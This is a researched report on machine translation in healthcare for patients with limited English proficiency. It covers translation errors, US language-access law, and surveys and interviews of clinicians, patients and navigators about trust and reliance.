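# Trust in Machine Translation in Healthcare for Patients with Limited English Proficiency

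## Language barriers, interpreters and machine translation in clinics

Machine translation software converts text or speech from one language into another without a human translator. Clinicians use it to talk with patients whose language they do not speak and to give them written instructions. Patients also use it on their own phones to read what a hospital has sent them. Research on the practice in the United States mostly concerns people with limited English proficiency (LEP). A person has LEP if they, or a household member answering for them, report on a census question that they speak English less than "very well."

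About 28.5 million people aged five and older met that definition in 2024, according to *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) from KFF, a health policy research organization. Papers that use earlier census data give 25 or 26 million. Many recent papers instead use the term "non-English language preference", which covers a slightly different group because someone may speak English very well at work and still want to hear a diagnosis in Korean. Among adults with LEP, 62% speak Spanish, 7% Chinese, 3% Vietnamese, 2% Arabic and 2% Tagalog, according to KFF's *Language Barriers in Health Care*. The remaining quarter or so speak many other languages, some of which have few interpreters and little text for training translation software.

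KFF found that about half of adults with LEP report having faced at least one language barrier in a health care setting. A meta-analysis by Chu and colleagues (2024), described in the review *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026), found that adults who did not share a language with their clinicians had higher odds of readmission and of returning to the emergency department. These patients are also more likely to have low incomes and gaps in insurance, either of which could send a person back to hospital. But the differences shrank where patients had access to verified interpretation. Because interpretation doesn't change a patient's income, this is better evidence that the language barrier itself causes harm, although hospitals that reliably supply interpreters may be better in other ways too.

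Interpreters work with speech and translators with writing. A qualified interpreter or translator has training and has passed an assessment for the task. Qualified professionals remain the standard for complex conversations. Van Lent and colleagues (2025) found that a shared language or a professional interpreter generally did better than informal interpreters and most digital tools.

*Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* (Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) reports that interpreters are underused, bilingual clinicians are scarce and translation teams are too small to meet demand. It describes a process in which a staff member submits a request, someone assigns it to a translator, and the translator works from scratch or from a template. In some hospitals, a second translator reviews the draft before the first one formats and delivers it. Hospitals without a translator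 for the language send the work to an outside company, which can take even longer. Translation can take days, but patients usually leave within hours of the doctor finishing the discharge instructions, so the realistic alternative to machine translation is often instructions in English.

### How the software produces a translation

A neural machine translation system is a model that developers train only to translate. They give it millions of sentence pairs, each an original with its translation, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it assigns a high probability to the translation in each pair. When a new sentence comes in, the software splits it into words and fragments of words, called tokens, and converts each into a list of numbers that depends on the tokens around it. "Discharge" from a hospital and "discharge" from a wound thus end up with different numbers. The system then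 writes its output one token at a time. At every step it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is, given the source sentence and the output so far, and chooses a likely one. For a source sentence x and a translation y of n tokens, the probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this calculation compares the finished sentence with the patient's chart or with a list of safe doses.

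A large language model (LLM), such as GPT or Claude, also writes token by token, but developers train it to continue text of every kind and then to follow instructions, of which "translate this into Spanish" is only one. According to Lopez and colleagues, neural translation systems led the field until 2023 but handled specialized terms and long passages poorly, whereas an LLM can process an entire document at once and simplify it while translating. They suggest using one prompt to tidy a messy, jargon-filled note and another to translate the result. The same flexibility lets an LLM add, soften or leave out content. Lopez and colleagues warn that LLMs can "hallucinate", or generate plausible but false text, and can lose information from the middle of long documents. They also report concern about accuracy in languages with little digital text, such as Quechua and Yorùbá.

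Spoken translation usually chains three programs together. Speech recognition turns the patient's voice into text, a translation model turns that text into English, and a speech synthesizer reads the English aloud. Each program works from the previous one's output, so errors can carry forward. Suppose speech recognition and translation each preserved the meaning of 95% of the utterances they received. Only about 90% would then come through both steps correctly. Briva-Iglesias lists accents, switching between languages, people talking over one another, background noise, unfinished sentences and strong emotion as things that make speech recognition difficult in clinics. Some newer models translate speech directly into speech, which removes the handovers between programs but may also remove the transcript that would have shown where a mistake began.

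All of these systems can produce a sentence that is fluent but wrong. Researchers distinguish fluency, how natural a translation reads, from adequacy, how completely and accurately it conveys the content. A model can learn fluency from any good text in the target language, but adequacy depends on the link to a particular source sentence, which can fail without making the translation less fluent. If a system drops the "not" from "do not take this with ibuprofen", the result is still grammatical and reads like an ordinary medical instruction. Systems can also mistranslate abbreviations. In 2023 the Chinese version of a New York City planning website credited the Chinese Communist Party with decisions on local building projects because Google's software had misread "CPC", which stood for the City Planning Commission. Readers could often spot older machine translation by its garbled grammar.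 Current systems seldom make such mistakes, so a discharge sheet can read very well even when it gives the wrong dose.

### Why neither side can check the output

Suppose a doctor writes "take one tablet every other day" and an app translates it into Vietnamese as "take one tablet every day". The Vietnamese is fluent, so nothing looks wrong to the patient, who cannot read the English. The doctor cannot read the Vietnamese, so neither of them can compare the two versions and catch the error. A qualified interpreter or translator is valuable partly because they are the only person in the exchange who can understand both versions.

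In conversation, a patient's answer can reveal a translation error. If a doctor asks about chest pain and gets an unrelated answer, both of them know that something has failed. But the error may go unnoticed if the answer also fits the mistranslated question. For example, a patient who says "yes" to a mistranslated question about allergies sounds just like one who says "yes" to the correct one. Errors in written translations are even harder to notice because the patient reads the text at home and acts on it alone.

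A clinician who has used a translation app two hundred times without a complaint still can't conclude that its translations were accurate, because patients may not know that an error occurred. If a patient returns to the emergency department with a bleed after a mistranslation, staff may assume the patient didn't follow instructions.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude of willingness to depend on something, expecting it to turn out well but knowing that it might not. A user who has never considered that an app could be wrong may look trusting, but has not weighed that risk. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and the arrangements around it. Briva-Iglesias defines it by whether trust is warranted because people can inspect, govern, challenge and correct what the system does, rather than by how much users trust it. Appropriate reliance is a pattern of decisions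 in which users accept a translation when it is good enough for the purpose and reject it otherwise.

Greater trust in machine translation can lead a clinic to use more dangerous translations as well as more safe ones. Much discussion of new technology overlooks this risk by treating distrust as an obstacle to remove. Suppose that 90 of 100 machine-translated instruction sheets are safe and 10 contain a clinically significant error, meaning one that could harm the patient or delay or impair their care. A wary clinic that cannot tell them apart uses 50 at random, on average 45 safe and 5 dangerous. After a reassuring training session, it uses 80, again at random, on average 72 safe and 8 dangerous. The clinic now trusts the translations more but is no better at spotting errors. If it had instead learned to spot most of the bad sheets, it might have used the same number of safe ones and only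 2 dangerous ones. A survey would show increased trust in both cases.

Whether a clinic should rely on machine translation depends on what its patients would get otherwise. Let p be the probability of a clinically significant error, H the harm if it reaches the patient, and D the harm of waiting for a qualified person or going without. Relying on the machine makes sense when p × H is smaller than D. If a patient is bleeding and no interpreter can be reached, D is very large and even a mediocre translation may be worth using. For consent to elective surgery, with an interpreter available by video in five minutes, D is close to zero and almost any p is too high. Distrust of the same software can therefore be correct in one situation and harmful in another. In practice, p is hard to estimate because studies can provide an average error rate for a language and a type of document, but the clinician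 needs the probability for a particular sentence.

Having a bilingual reviewer does not eliminate the problem. Lopez and colleagues worry that translators who review machine drafts will come to depend on them and stop evaluating them properly. They propose that the software occasionally prompt reviewers to justify leaving a sentence unedited.

### The human-review rule and federal language policy

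US law addresses the checking problem by requiring a person who knows both languages. Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits the healthcare organizations it covers from discriminating on the basis of national origin, among other grounds, and this protection includes people with LEP. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set the current language requirements in a May 2024 regulation. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the section published in the online federal code (eCFR), requires a hospital or clinic to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs interpretation and to use a qualified translator for required written translation, both free of charge. Staff may not require patients to bring their own interpreter, and they may rely on a child to interpret only temporarily in an emergency, while they find a qualified interpreter.

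Machine translation has its own clause. A qualified human translator must review the output if any one of the following is true:

- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The clause does not require human review of every machine translation before a patient sees it, although Lopez and colleagues write as though it does. Nguyen (2026) explains in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, an article for the law firm Sheppard Mullin, that HHS considered a request for such a requirement and declined. HHS also declined to make hospitals tell patients when they use machine translation. In practice the difference may be small, since Nguyen expects many healthcare documents to meet at least one of the conditions for review. A medication list would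 meet them, for example, though a parking notice might not.

According to Nguyen, HHS accepted in a December 2024 letter to providers that a translator may be unable to check a text until an urgent situation has passed. It still called for review "as soon as practicable" and advised warning patients that a machine-translated document may contain errors. This approach is hard to apply to speech, because nobody can review a live utterance before the patient hears it. The duty to offer a qualified interpreter still applies, but Nguyen finds that the framework as a whole neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes AI tools. Some states have begun to address this gap. California requires a disclaimer on AI communications to patients that no human has reviewed, and a bill pending in the state's Senate in May 2026 would prevent unreviewed AI from counting as a "qualified interpreter" or "qualified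 translator".

HHS based the review requirement on its conclusion that error rates in all the studies it had reviewed were "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings", as quoted by the language-industry news service Slator in *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. More recent comparisons are more favorable, at least for Spanish.

The review clause was still in the federal code on July 20, 2026. A federal court had struck down parts of the 2024 regulation in October 2025, but those parts concerned gender identity, and HHS (2026) notified healthcare organizations in June that the core protections remained in effect. Related law has changed more. On July 23 HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the older law against national-origin discrimination by recipients of federal money. A practice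 has a disparate impact when it treats everyone alike but still excludes some people, such as giving every patient the same English form. Under Title VI the department will now act only on intentional discrimination, though it will consider statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent. The Section 1557 regulation does not depend on disparate impact because it imposes its duties directly, so a hospital that skips a required review has broken the rule whatever its intentions. But patients and advocates have lost a second legal route to the same end.

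On March 1, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language and revoked a 2000 order on access for people with LEP. That April, the Department of Justice withdrew its longstanding language guidance for recipients of federal funds, according to *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025), from Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program. In July 2025, the department advised agencies to cut non-essential services in other languages and to use AI for translation, according to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site. Hospitals that use this kind of tool must have a translator check its output.

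According to the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*, the order and the July memorandum bind only federal agencies and do not change the duties of hospitals and other funding recipients. This may not be obvious to providers. KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* predicted confusion among those still subject to other language-access laws, and federal actions since then have all moved away from language access. The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own guidance to funding recipients in July 2026. On November 12, the Justice Department issued new guidance that agencies "should strive to operate solely in English", as quoted in Political Wire's *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only* (2026). This guidance is also addressed to federal agencies, not hospitals, and is open for public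 comment until January 11, 2027.

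## Interviews and surveys of clinicians

Hospitals seldom tell their staff when to use a translation app, so the decision usually falls to whoever is with the patient. For *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings*, Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi (2022) interviewed 20 US physicians, surgeons, nurses and midwives about how they handle language barriers and when they use translation apps. The video interviews lasted 20 to 45 minutes each. Eight of the clinicians worked in family medicine, seven in obstetrics and gynecology, and one each in cardiology, nephrology, orthopedic surgery, trauma surgery and emergency medicine. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same 20 interviews, so the two papers amount to one study.

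### What 20 US clinicians did and feared

Nineteen of the 20 clinicians had used Google Translate to check individual words in a language they already knew fairly well. One obstetrician looked up Spanish terms while counseling patients and could tell whether the translations were right. According to Deng and colleagues, the obstetrician avoided the app for other languages because they could not check its translations.

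Far fewer seem to have used it to talk with a patient whose language they could not read. Mehandru and colleagues also write that only "a handful" of participants had used translation systems, which contradicts the figure of 19 unless "a handful" refers only to participants who had used them for such conversations. If so, the study's evidence about trust in output the user cannot read comes from a few people.

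The clinicians interviewed described machine translation mostly as a last resort. A family physician on 6 a.m. rounds would wait 15 minutes on hold for an interpreter in a rarer language, then give up and use Google Translate out of "sheer desperation". Another could not find a Russian interpreter on a Sunday, so doctor and patient typed messages to each other. Time mattered even when an interpreter was available. Many participants said interpreting could double the length of a visit, and a nephrologist thought it wasn't worth calling an interpreter for one or two short questions.

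The clinicians knew that Google Translate was not a medical product, and they worried about errors they couldn't notice. They had a similar worry about human interpreters. One obstetrician who understands a lot of Spanish sometimes had to correct interpreters, and she wondered what patients were hearing in languages she didn't know. Part of the distrust therefore applies to any conversation the clinician cannot follow, whether a person or software is translating.

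They also feared being blamed. The nephrologist would have called an interpreter before asking for a patient's consent, because "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate." This fear affected which conversations the clinicians considered low-stakes. They included taking a medical history, partly because it carries less legal risk than consent to surgery. But a history covers allergies and current medicines, and a mistranslated answer about either can injure a patient. The clinicians were weighing their own risk along with the patient's, and the conversation that is riskiest for the clinician may not be the riskiest for the patient.

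Some failures of communication had little to do with translation. Patients told the doctor that they understood, then expressed doubts to a nurse. The clinicians attributed this to the doctor's authority and to cultural habits of deference. Many patients knew little about medicine in any language, so when a patient was confused, the clinician couldn't tell whether the translation was wrong or the idea was unfamiliar. Stigma could also rule out an interpreter. One family physician recalled a Russian-speaking woman who learned during pregnancy that she had HIV and did not want anyone else to know. With nobody to interpret, the doctor could not explain the antiretroviral drugs during the delivery or the baby's blood tests. An app might have suited this patient better than even the best interpreter because it would not have required a third person in the room.

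The clinicians had developed ways to catch misunderstandings. They avoided jargon, drew pictures and checked whether a patient's expression matched the news. They also used teach-back, asking patients to repeat instructions in their own words. One doctor whose clinic could not find a Marshallese interpreter mimed the plan and had the patient mime it back. Another doctor stopped every two or three sentences during complicated consent discussions and asked the interpreter to say in English what they had just told the patient. Mehandru and colleagues call this backtranslation. Researchers also use that name for a software feature that later experiments tested.

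Clinicians used several of these checks on interpreters, but not all of them work with an app. An interpreter, for example, can explain a word choice when a doctor questions it. Teach-back is possible with an app, but the patient's reply passes through the same software, so the translation may garble a correct reply or make a wrong one look right.

Participants repeatedly said they wanted a hospital board or medical society to vet any translation tool. Mehandru and colleagues interpret this as a wish for rigorous evaluation, including randomized trials. It could equally be a wish for institutional backing, because an endorsement would protect clinicians from blame even if it did not reduce errors.

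### How use and distrust overlap

Twenty interviews can reveal a reason for distrust but not how many clinicians share it. *Healthcare providers' use and acceptance of translation technologies in multilingual healthcare settings* (Kreienbrinck, Hanft-Robert and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 443 completed questionnaires from healthcare and psychosocial staff in Germany and Romania, who were surveyed online between September 30 and December 31, 2025. About 43% of the respondents worked mainly in mental health care, and more than a quarter of the German respondents belonged to a group made up almost entirely of paramedics and emergency technicians. The table shows how respondents had dealt with language barriers in the previous three months and what they saw as obstacles to using translation technology.

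| | Germany (258) | Romania (185) | Both (443) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a translation app | 74.0% | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| Spoke a shared language | 62.0% | 43.2% | 54.2% |
| Had adult relatives or friends interpret | 56.6% | 38.4% | 49.0% |
| Had a minor interpret | 38.0% | 3.2% | 23.5% |
| Used a qualified interpreter | 30.6% | 4.3% | 19.6% |
| Named accuracy as an obstacle | 69.8% | 42.2% | 58.2% |
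| Named data privacy as an obstacle | 52.7% | 24.3% | 40.9% |
| Named limited language options as an obstacle | 20.5% | 21.1% | 20.8% |
| Saw no obstacles | 3.1% | 25.4% | 12.4% |

The figures for use count anyone who had used a method at least once, so they do not mean that apps handled three times as many conversations as qualified interpreters did. More respondents had relied on a patient's underage relative or friend than on a qualified interpreter, and a clinician who doubts an app may still prefer it to a child.

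Many of the people who doubted the apps also used them. In Germany, 191 of the 258 respondents had used an app in the previous three months, and 180 named accuracy as an obstacle. Since only 78 did not name it, at least 113 respondents (44%) had used an app and also doubted its accuracy. Their doubts may not have been strong, however, because someone who had once seen an odd translation could tick the same box as someone who thought the app was dangerous.

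Only 3.6% of respondents said their workplace had guidelines on translation technology, 2.7% had received training, and 44% relied on their own devices. Google Translate was by far the most familiar tool; 83% had used it at some point, compared with 4% for LLMs such as ChatGPT. The doubts in this survey are therefore mostly about Google Translate, and most of the respondents who expressed them would not have experienced improvements in LLMs.

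App use looks less common among staff who were not selected for their contact with language barriers. *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (Vieira, 2024) surveyed 2,520 UK professionals through an online research panel. About 81% worked in health and social care and the rest in legal services, the police and emergency services. A third had used machine translation at work, whereas 65% of respondents to the German and Romanian survey had used an app in just three months. That survey was open only to people who regularly met patients with limited proficiency in the local language, which probably explains much of the difference.

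The UK users were very satisfied. Of the 829 who completed the main questionnaire, 89% disagreed that the tools had made their work more difficult. Yet 72% said their workplace training had never mentioned machine translation. They most often needed to translate from English into Polish, which few of them spoke, so many of them were satisfied with translations they could not read.

### Why concern about accuracy did not predict intention to use

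Kreienbrinck and colleagues also tested which attitudes went with a willingness to use translation tools in future. They used the technology acceptance model, a standard framework in which people's intention to use a technology depends largely on how useful and how easy they think it is. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers averaged the answers into scores for usefulness, ease of use, general attitude and intention. They then fitted a linear regression to 257 German respondents, which estimates how strongly each score goes with intention when the other scores stay the same:

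intention = 0.44 × usefulness + 0.23 × attitude + 0.18 × ease of use + unexplained remainder

Each score is expressed as the number of standard deviations from the average, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. The coefficient (beta) of 0.44 means that respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on usefulness scored on average 0.44 standard deviations higher on intention, if their other two scores were equal. On the original scale, a difference of about 0.7 points in usefulness went with a difference of about 0.4 points in intention. Together, the three scores accounted for 55% of the variation in intention.

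A second model added age, encouragement from the employer, concern about accuracy, concern about privacy, and whether respondents would use the tools more if their workplace provided advanced ones. The coefficient for usefulness barely changed, at 0.42. The coefficients for concern about accuracy (0.03, p = 0.76) and privacy (−0.04, p = 0.64) were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Together, the five additions raised the explained variation by only 1.5 percentage points.

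Doubts about accuracy may still affect behavior. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from −0.16 to 0.22, so a modest relationship in either direction remains possible. The model could also hide an effect because it compares people with the same usefulness rating. A clinician who expects errors will probably rate the app as less useful, and the model removes any influence doubt has through that rating. Something similar seems to have happened with workplace access to better tools, which had a correlation of 0.25 with intention but a coefficient of only 0.08 in the full model.

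Experience could also mask a relationship between doubt and use. People who often use an app have more chances to see it fail, so use may create doubt while doubt discourages use, and the two effects could cancel out. The differences between the countries fit this idea, since German respondents used apps more and worried more about accuracy. Kreienbrinck and colleagues suggest that the Romanians may have rated the tools more favorably because they had seen fewer failures, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

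The large coefficient for usefulness also needs caution. Agreeing that an app is useful is close to saying that one intends to use it, so the two scores may partly measure the same opinion. The survey also measured everything at once, so it cannot establish that the belief in usefulness came before the intention to use the app.

Kreienbrinck and colleagues propose that concern may affect which tools clinicians use and in which situations, without changing their general intention to use them. Their data cannot test this because the intention score did not distinguish between situations. But the idea fits the US interviews, in which clinicians judged each case by its stakes, and a survey from the Netherlands. *Machine translation at the hospital* (Valdez, van Heeswijk and Warren, 2025) surveyed 84 healthcare professionals at Leiden's university hospital, of whom 71 used digital translation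 tools when they could not communicate in Dutch. Of the 81 who answered the question, 62 said the tools were inappropriate in some situations, most often delivering bad news, which 53 named. Only seven had used Google Translate to deliver bad news, compared with 49 who had used it during treatment.

The most plausible explanation is therefore that concern determines where clinicians use an app, but the concern in Leiden may not have been mainly about accuracy. Only ten people named diagnostic interviews as unsuitable, and 20 had used Google Translate when making a diagnosis, even though a missing "not" could do more physical harm there than in a conversation about a prognosis that nobody can change. Staff may have been more cautious about conversations that require tact than about those that require precision. This has some justification, since a doctor has only one chance to break bad news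 well but can repeat a diagnostic question if the answer makes no sense.

The scoping review *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice* also reports that clinicians use Google Translate in lower-stakes conversations. One of its examples, history-taking, comes from the study by Mehandru and colleagues, so the review's evidence is only partly independent of that study.

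### Which reasons better translation could answer

Better software would remove only some of the clinicians' reasons for distrust, most clearly translation errors and missing languages. Kreienbrinck, Hanft-Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of translation technologies to overcome language barriers*, interviewed 175 people about mental health care in Germany, South Africa, Romania, the Netherlands and China, including 27 healthcare staff. A German provider complained that the app supplied by their employer lacked many of the languages spoken by refugees from Afghanistan, Syria and Ukraine. Participants in several countries said that the tools lost nuance and struggled with medical and psychiatric terms.

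More accurate translations would not by themselves reassure a clinician who cannot read them. They would justify more trust only if someone measured the improvement in the relevant language and told the clinician, or if the software could flag sentences that may be wrong.

The nephrologist's complaint about liability was that nobody would take responsibility for the choice of tool. A hospital could fix that with today's software by approving a tool for stated purposes and accepting responsibility for its use. A lower error rate would mean fewer cases in which people looked for someone to blame, but the hospital would still have to take these steps even if the software were perfect.

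In the interviews by Kreienbrinck and colleagues, concern about data protection was strongest among Germans and among healthcare providers. One German provider was skeptical about sharing medical details with Google. Even a flawless translation would not resolve that objection, but a hospital could address it with a secure contract or with software that runs on its own machines. *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* reports that US clinicians are also concerned about privacy, as well as accuracy and the loss of human services.

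Loss of rapport is the hardest of these reasons to address. One German provider in the Kreienbrinck interviews estimated that psychosocial communication is 80% relationship, and felt that humor and warmth disappear when people must take turns speaking to a device. Another disliked passing a phone back and forth. Faster speech translation could reduce the awkwardness, but some participants valued having a person present who can recognize distress, which more accurate translation cannot provide. Cultural distance and low health literacy also remain even when the translation is accurate. LLMs may help patients with low health literacy by simplifying the text, and some US clinics employ "cultural navigators" from the patient's own community to help with cultural distance.

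The behavior of psychosocial staff fits this concern about rapport. In the survey by Kreienbrinck and colleagues, 53% of psychotherapists, psychologists, social workers and similar staff had used a translation app in the previous three months, compared with 75% of nurses and 88% of the group dominated by paramedics. The difference was larger for whole conversations, where 11% of psychosocial staff used the tools, compared with 55% of the paramedic group. In Germany, psychosocial staff had an average intention score of 3.4 out of 5, lower than nurses (3.8) and the paramedic group (4.0).

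The nature of the work may be only part of the explanation. Half of the psychosocial staff said that language barriers affected no more than 5.5% of their interactions, compared with a median of 20% for the paramedic group, so many of the psychosocial staff had less need of an app. Paramedics also have little time to find an interpreter, whereas a therapist can often book one for the next session.

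The evidence does not show which reason matters most to clinicians overall. Kreienbrinck and colleagues report obstacles that include accuracy, privacy and limited languages but not liability or rapport, so the 58% for accuracy does not show that it matters more to clinicians than those two. They also based the questionnaire partly on early findings from their team's interviews, so it is less surprising that the two studies raise similar concerns.

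### Limits of the evidence and its relevance to English-speaking countries

These studies record what clinicians noticed and remembered, and none of them checked a translation. In Leiden, 66 of the 84 respondents said they had never felt the tools threatened a patient's health, but staff may never learn of errors in a language they cannot read. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* similarly criticizes earlier research on voice translation for relying largely on users' reports of satisfaction. Its own small comparison, drawn from real clinic conversations, found many clinically significant errors.

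Clinicians may also misreport their use of machine translation. They might hide it if their employer discourages it, or remember being more careful than they were. Stated intentions are even weaker evidence of use, because a clinician may intend to use an app and then find an interpreter.

The survey percentages may not hold for German or Romanian clinicians in general. Kreienbrinck and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, professional associations, social media and colleagues' recommendations, so they could not calculate a response rate, and people interested in language or technology may have been more likely to take part. Of the 777 who started the survey, 41% did not finish, and those who finished differed from the others in profession and workplace. The finding that many respondents doubted machine translation and still used it is harder to dismiss, but their exact share could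 easily be different elsewhere.

Some of the findings probably apply in English-speaking countries. Vieira's UK respondents had also received little guidance and often used their own devices, and US clinicians also worry about privacy and accuracy. The balance between apps and interpreters is more likely to differ. Patients in the European Union have no common right to a medical interpreter, according to *Legal, ethical, and policy challenges of artificial intelligence translation tools in healthcare*, whereas the Section 1557 rule requires US hospitals to offer one, so German clinicians may have more reason than US ones to use an app. However, the US interviews show that an interpreter is not always available at six in the morning, despite the legal duty.

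German respondents most often met speakers of Arabic, Turkish and Russian, while most US adults with LEP speak Spanish. Far more text is available for training translation software in Spanish, and many US clinicians know enough Spanish to catch an obvious mistake. The German respondents' doubts about accuracy may therefore be more relevant to US patients who speak less common languages than to those who speak Spanish.

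Clinicians in Leiden and Romania can also often use a language that they and the patient both partly speak, as an alternative to an app. All 84 respondents in Leiden said that they try English or another shared language when a patient does not speak Dutch, and English was the foreign language that Romanian respondents encountered most often. US and British clinicians have usually tried English already by the time a language barrier appears, so they have one fewer alternative to an app or an interpreter.

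## Interviews with patients, families and patient navigators

Patients and their families do much of their machine translation at home, where clinicians don't see the output. For example, a parent might photograph medicine instructions or paste a test result into Google Translate. Researchers have only recently begun to ask these users for their views, and Lynch, Witt and Fernandez's 2026 list of questions that need study still includes patients' perceptions of AI language services.

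### How families already use translation apps

Patient portals are websites or apps where people can read their test results and clinical notes and exchange messages with clinicians. Tse, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, interviewed 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers at a children's hospital network in Northern California between June and December 2023. All of them had a child under 12 with a chronic condition, 15 had not finished high school, and 18 spoke English "not well" or "not at all". The network's portal had Spanish menus and accepted messages in Spanish, but did not translate notes, reports or medication instructions.

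Fourteen of the 20 caregivers used machine translation to read the portal, and 10 often asked their children or other relatives to translate, so at least four did both. The interviewers added questions about these workarounds only after caregivers began mentioning them, so the true numbers may be higher. One caregiver would open a message on one phone and photograph it with another to get a translation. Another caregiver put a result about their son's liver into a translator, and the wording suggested that he had something very serious. After looking for more information, the caregiver concluded that the translation was wrong.

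That parent found the error because it frightened them into searching. If the translation had made an abnormal result sound normal, they would have had no reason to look further. The mistakes that patients describe in interviews are therefore likely to include too many false alarms and too few cases of false reassurance, which can be more dangerous.

All 20 caregivers wanted the portal translated into their own language, and some suggested adding a button. Their answers show a need for translation but are weak evidence that they trust machine translation, because they were comparing a button with copying text between apps or asking a daughter for help. A built-in button would save time, but its translations might not be more accurate. Families might also trust it more than Google Translate because the hospital supplied it.

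*Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* covers more languages, drawing on interviews with 20 caregivers, who used 11 languages between them, and 22 clinicians at a large children's hospital in the mid-Atlantic region from May to August 2024. These caregivers also used Google Translate for forms, portal messages and medicine instructions. A Spanish speaker relied on it to find out how many times a day to give a daughter her medicine. An Uzbek speaker recorded translated messages before calling the clinic and played them over the phone. When a Pashto speaker's daughter had severe tooth pain and nobody could find an interpreter, the parent put everything into Google Translate, calling it "our only option."

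Some of these uses are riskier than the ones clinicians allow themselves. The nephrologist interviewed by Mehandru and colleagues would have called an interpreter for consent, but a Russian-speaking caregiver at the children's hospital used Google Translate when signing consent forms and found it good enough. The nephrologist could phone an interpreter, while a parent with a form in English may have nobody to call, since hospitals seldom provide interpreters for paperwork read at home.

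Patients have also found ways to check the output. *Google Translate is our best friend here* (2025) reports interviews with migrants in the Netherlands about "Maria", a fictional newcomer from Portugal who receives a vaccination letter in Dutch. *Using the vignette technique to research health communication* (Valdez, 2025) explains that a made-up character lets people discuss trust and vulnerability without revealing their own experiences. Machine translation was the interviewees' most common strategy and often the first one they mentioned. They also asked people in their community to translate the text or confirm the app's version, and some switched to English. A bilingual friend can compare the two versions, but the patient has to know such a person and be willing to show them a medical letter.

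### Why some patients prefer a machine

The most direct comparison of software with human interpreters comes from a study of 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients, published in *NEJM Catalyst* in March 2026. According to Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026), the patients first completed surveys about their acculturation (how far they had adopted the language and customs of their new country), their confidence in managing their own health, and their skill with digital health tools. They then watched simulated post-surgery consultations, some with an AI interpreter and others with a human interpreter on video, and discussed both in interviews. Because all the patients judged the same standardized scenes, their opinions could not differ because one had a kinder surgeon or a worse connection. But the patients only watched, so none had to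 make their own accent or symptoms understood.

Participants valued the AI interpreter for its speed, convenience and privacy, and because it let patient and doctor speak more directly. These advantages mattered most in routine or urgent exchanges with little emotion. *AI Medical Interpreter Findings in the NEJM Catalyst Study* (Abramovitch, 2026) quotes one participant as saying, "With AI I feel like no one else is listening." Abramovitch co-founded No Barrier, whose AI interpreter the researchers tested, and so has a reason to choose favorable remarks.

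Caregivers at the children's hospital had not seen that product but gave similar reasons. One Spanish speaker said a device would be more comfortable than an interpreter for undressing or discussing intimate matters. Another turned the video screen away during private conversations and had sometimes withheld information because of the interpreter. A patient advocate quoted by the Language Interaction Lab (2026) thought that fear of embarrassment or judgment stops people from sharing their feelings or a doctor's advice, and that "AI removes that social judgment."

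Hudelson and Chappuis (2024), in *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication*, asked patients in Geneva whether they would prefer an app or an interpreter for intimate subjects, after real consultations through the speech app Microsoft Translator. Of the 30 who answered, 23 preferred the app or would accept either, and seven preferred an interpreter. The result probably overstates enthusiasm for the app. Clinicians usually put the question to their own patients, who may have wanted to be polite. The researchers had also told clinicians to avoid the app for conversations they expected to be emotional, so many of the patients were probably guessing how an intimate conversation through it would feel.

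Embarrassment can also affect the quality of care. If a patient hides a symptom because a stranger is listening, the doctor gets an incomplete history even when the interpreting is perfect. A patient who speaks freely through a translation app might give the doctor more useful information, even if the app garbles an occasional phrase. However, none of these studies measured whether patients disclosed more when using a machine.

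Caregivers also complained about waiting, describing weekends in the emergency room without an interpreter, slow connections at night and calls that dropped halfway through. Sometimes the interpreter was the problem. An intensive care doctor switched to Google Translate several times because the interpreters were inaudible or the answers made no sense, and one family asked to turn the interpreter service off. An Uzbek-speaking caregiver disliked having to shorten sentences for an interpreter and leave out details about the child's condition. An app may not remove the need for short sentences, because the Geneva conversations also went most smoothly when clinicians used simple language and spoke in short turns.

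### Dialect, emotion and the wish for a person

Spanish varies from country to country, and several surgical patients doubted that software would know the words they use. Abramovitch writes that No Barrier supports the Spanish of Mexico, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Puerto Rico and the United States. The list omits Guatemala and Honduras, whose speakers featured prominently in a study of patient navigators, people who accompany patients to appointments, translate for them and help with forms.

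*Designing Beyond Language* (Huang, Rodriguez et al., 2025) interviewed 14 navigators from eight US organizations that serve Spanish-speaking patients. Each hour-long interview used six storyboards, four-panel cartoons in which a patient meets a problem, tries an AI tool and reflects on the result. One navigator, a school liaison from Mexico, said that children from Guatemala and Honduras used words she had never heard. A Guatemalan student described his condition to her as "falling asleep" while she was trying to explain seizures. Navigators generally thought that patients still understood the main points and that unfamiliar words mostly made them less comfortable. The student's case looks more serious, since a doctor who heard "falling asleep" might investigate the wrong problem.

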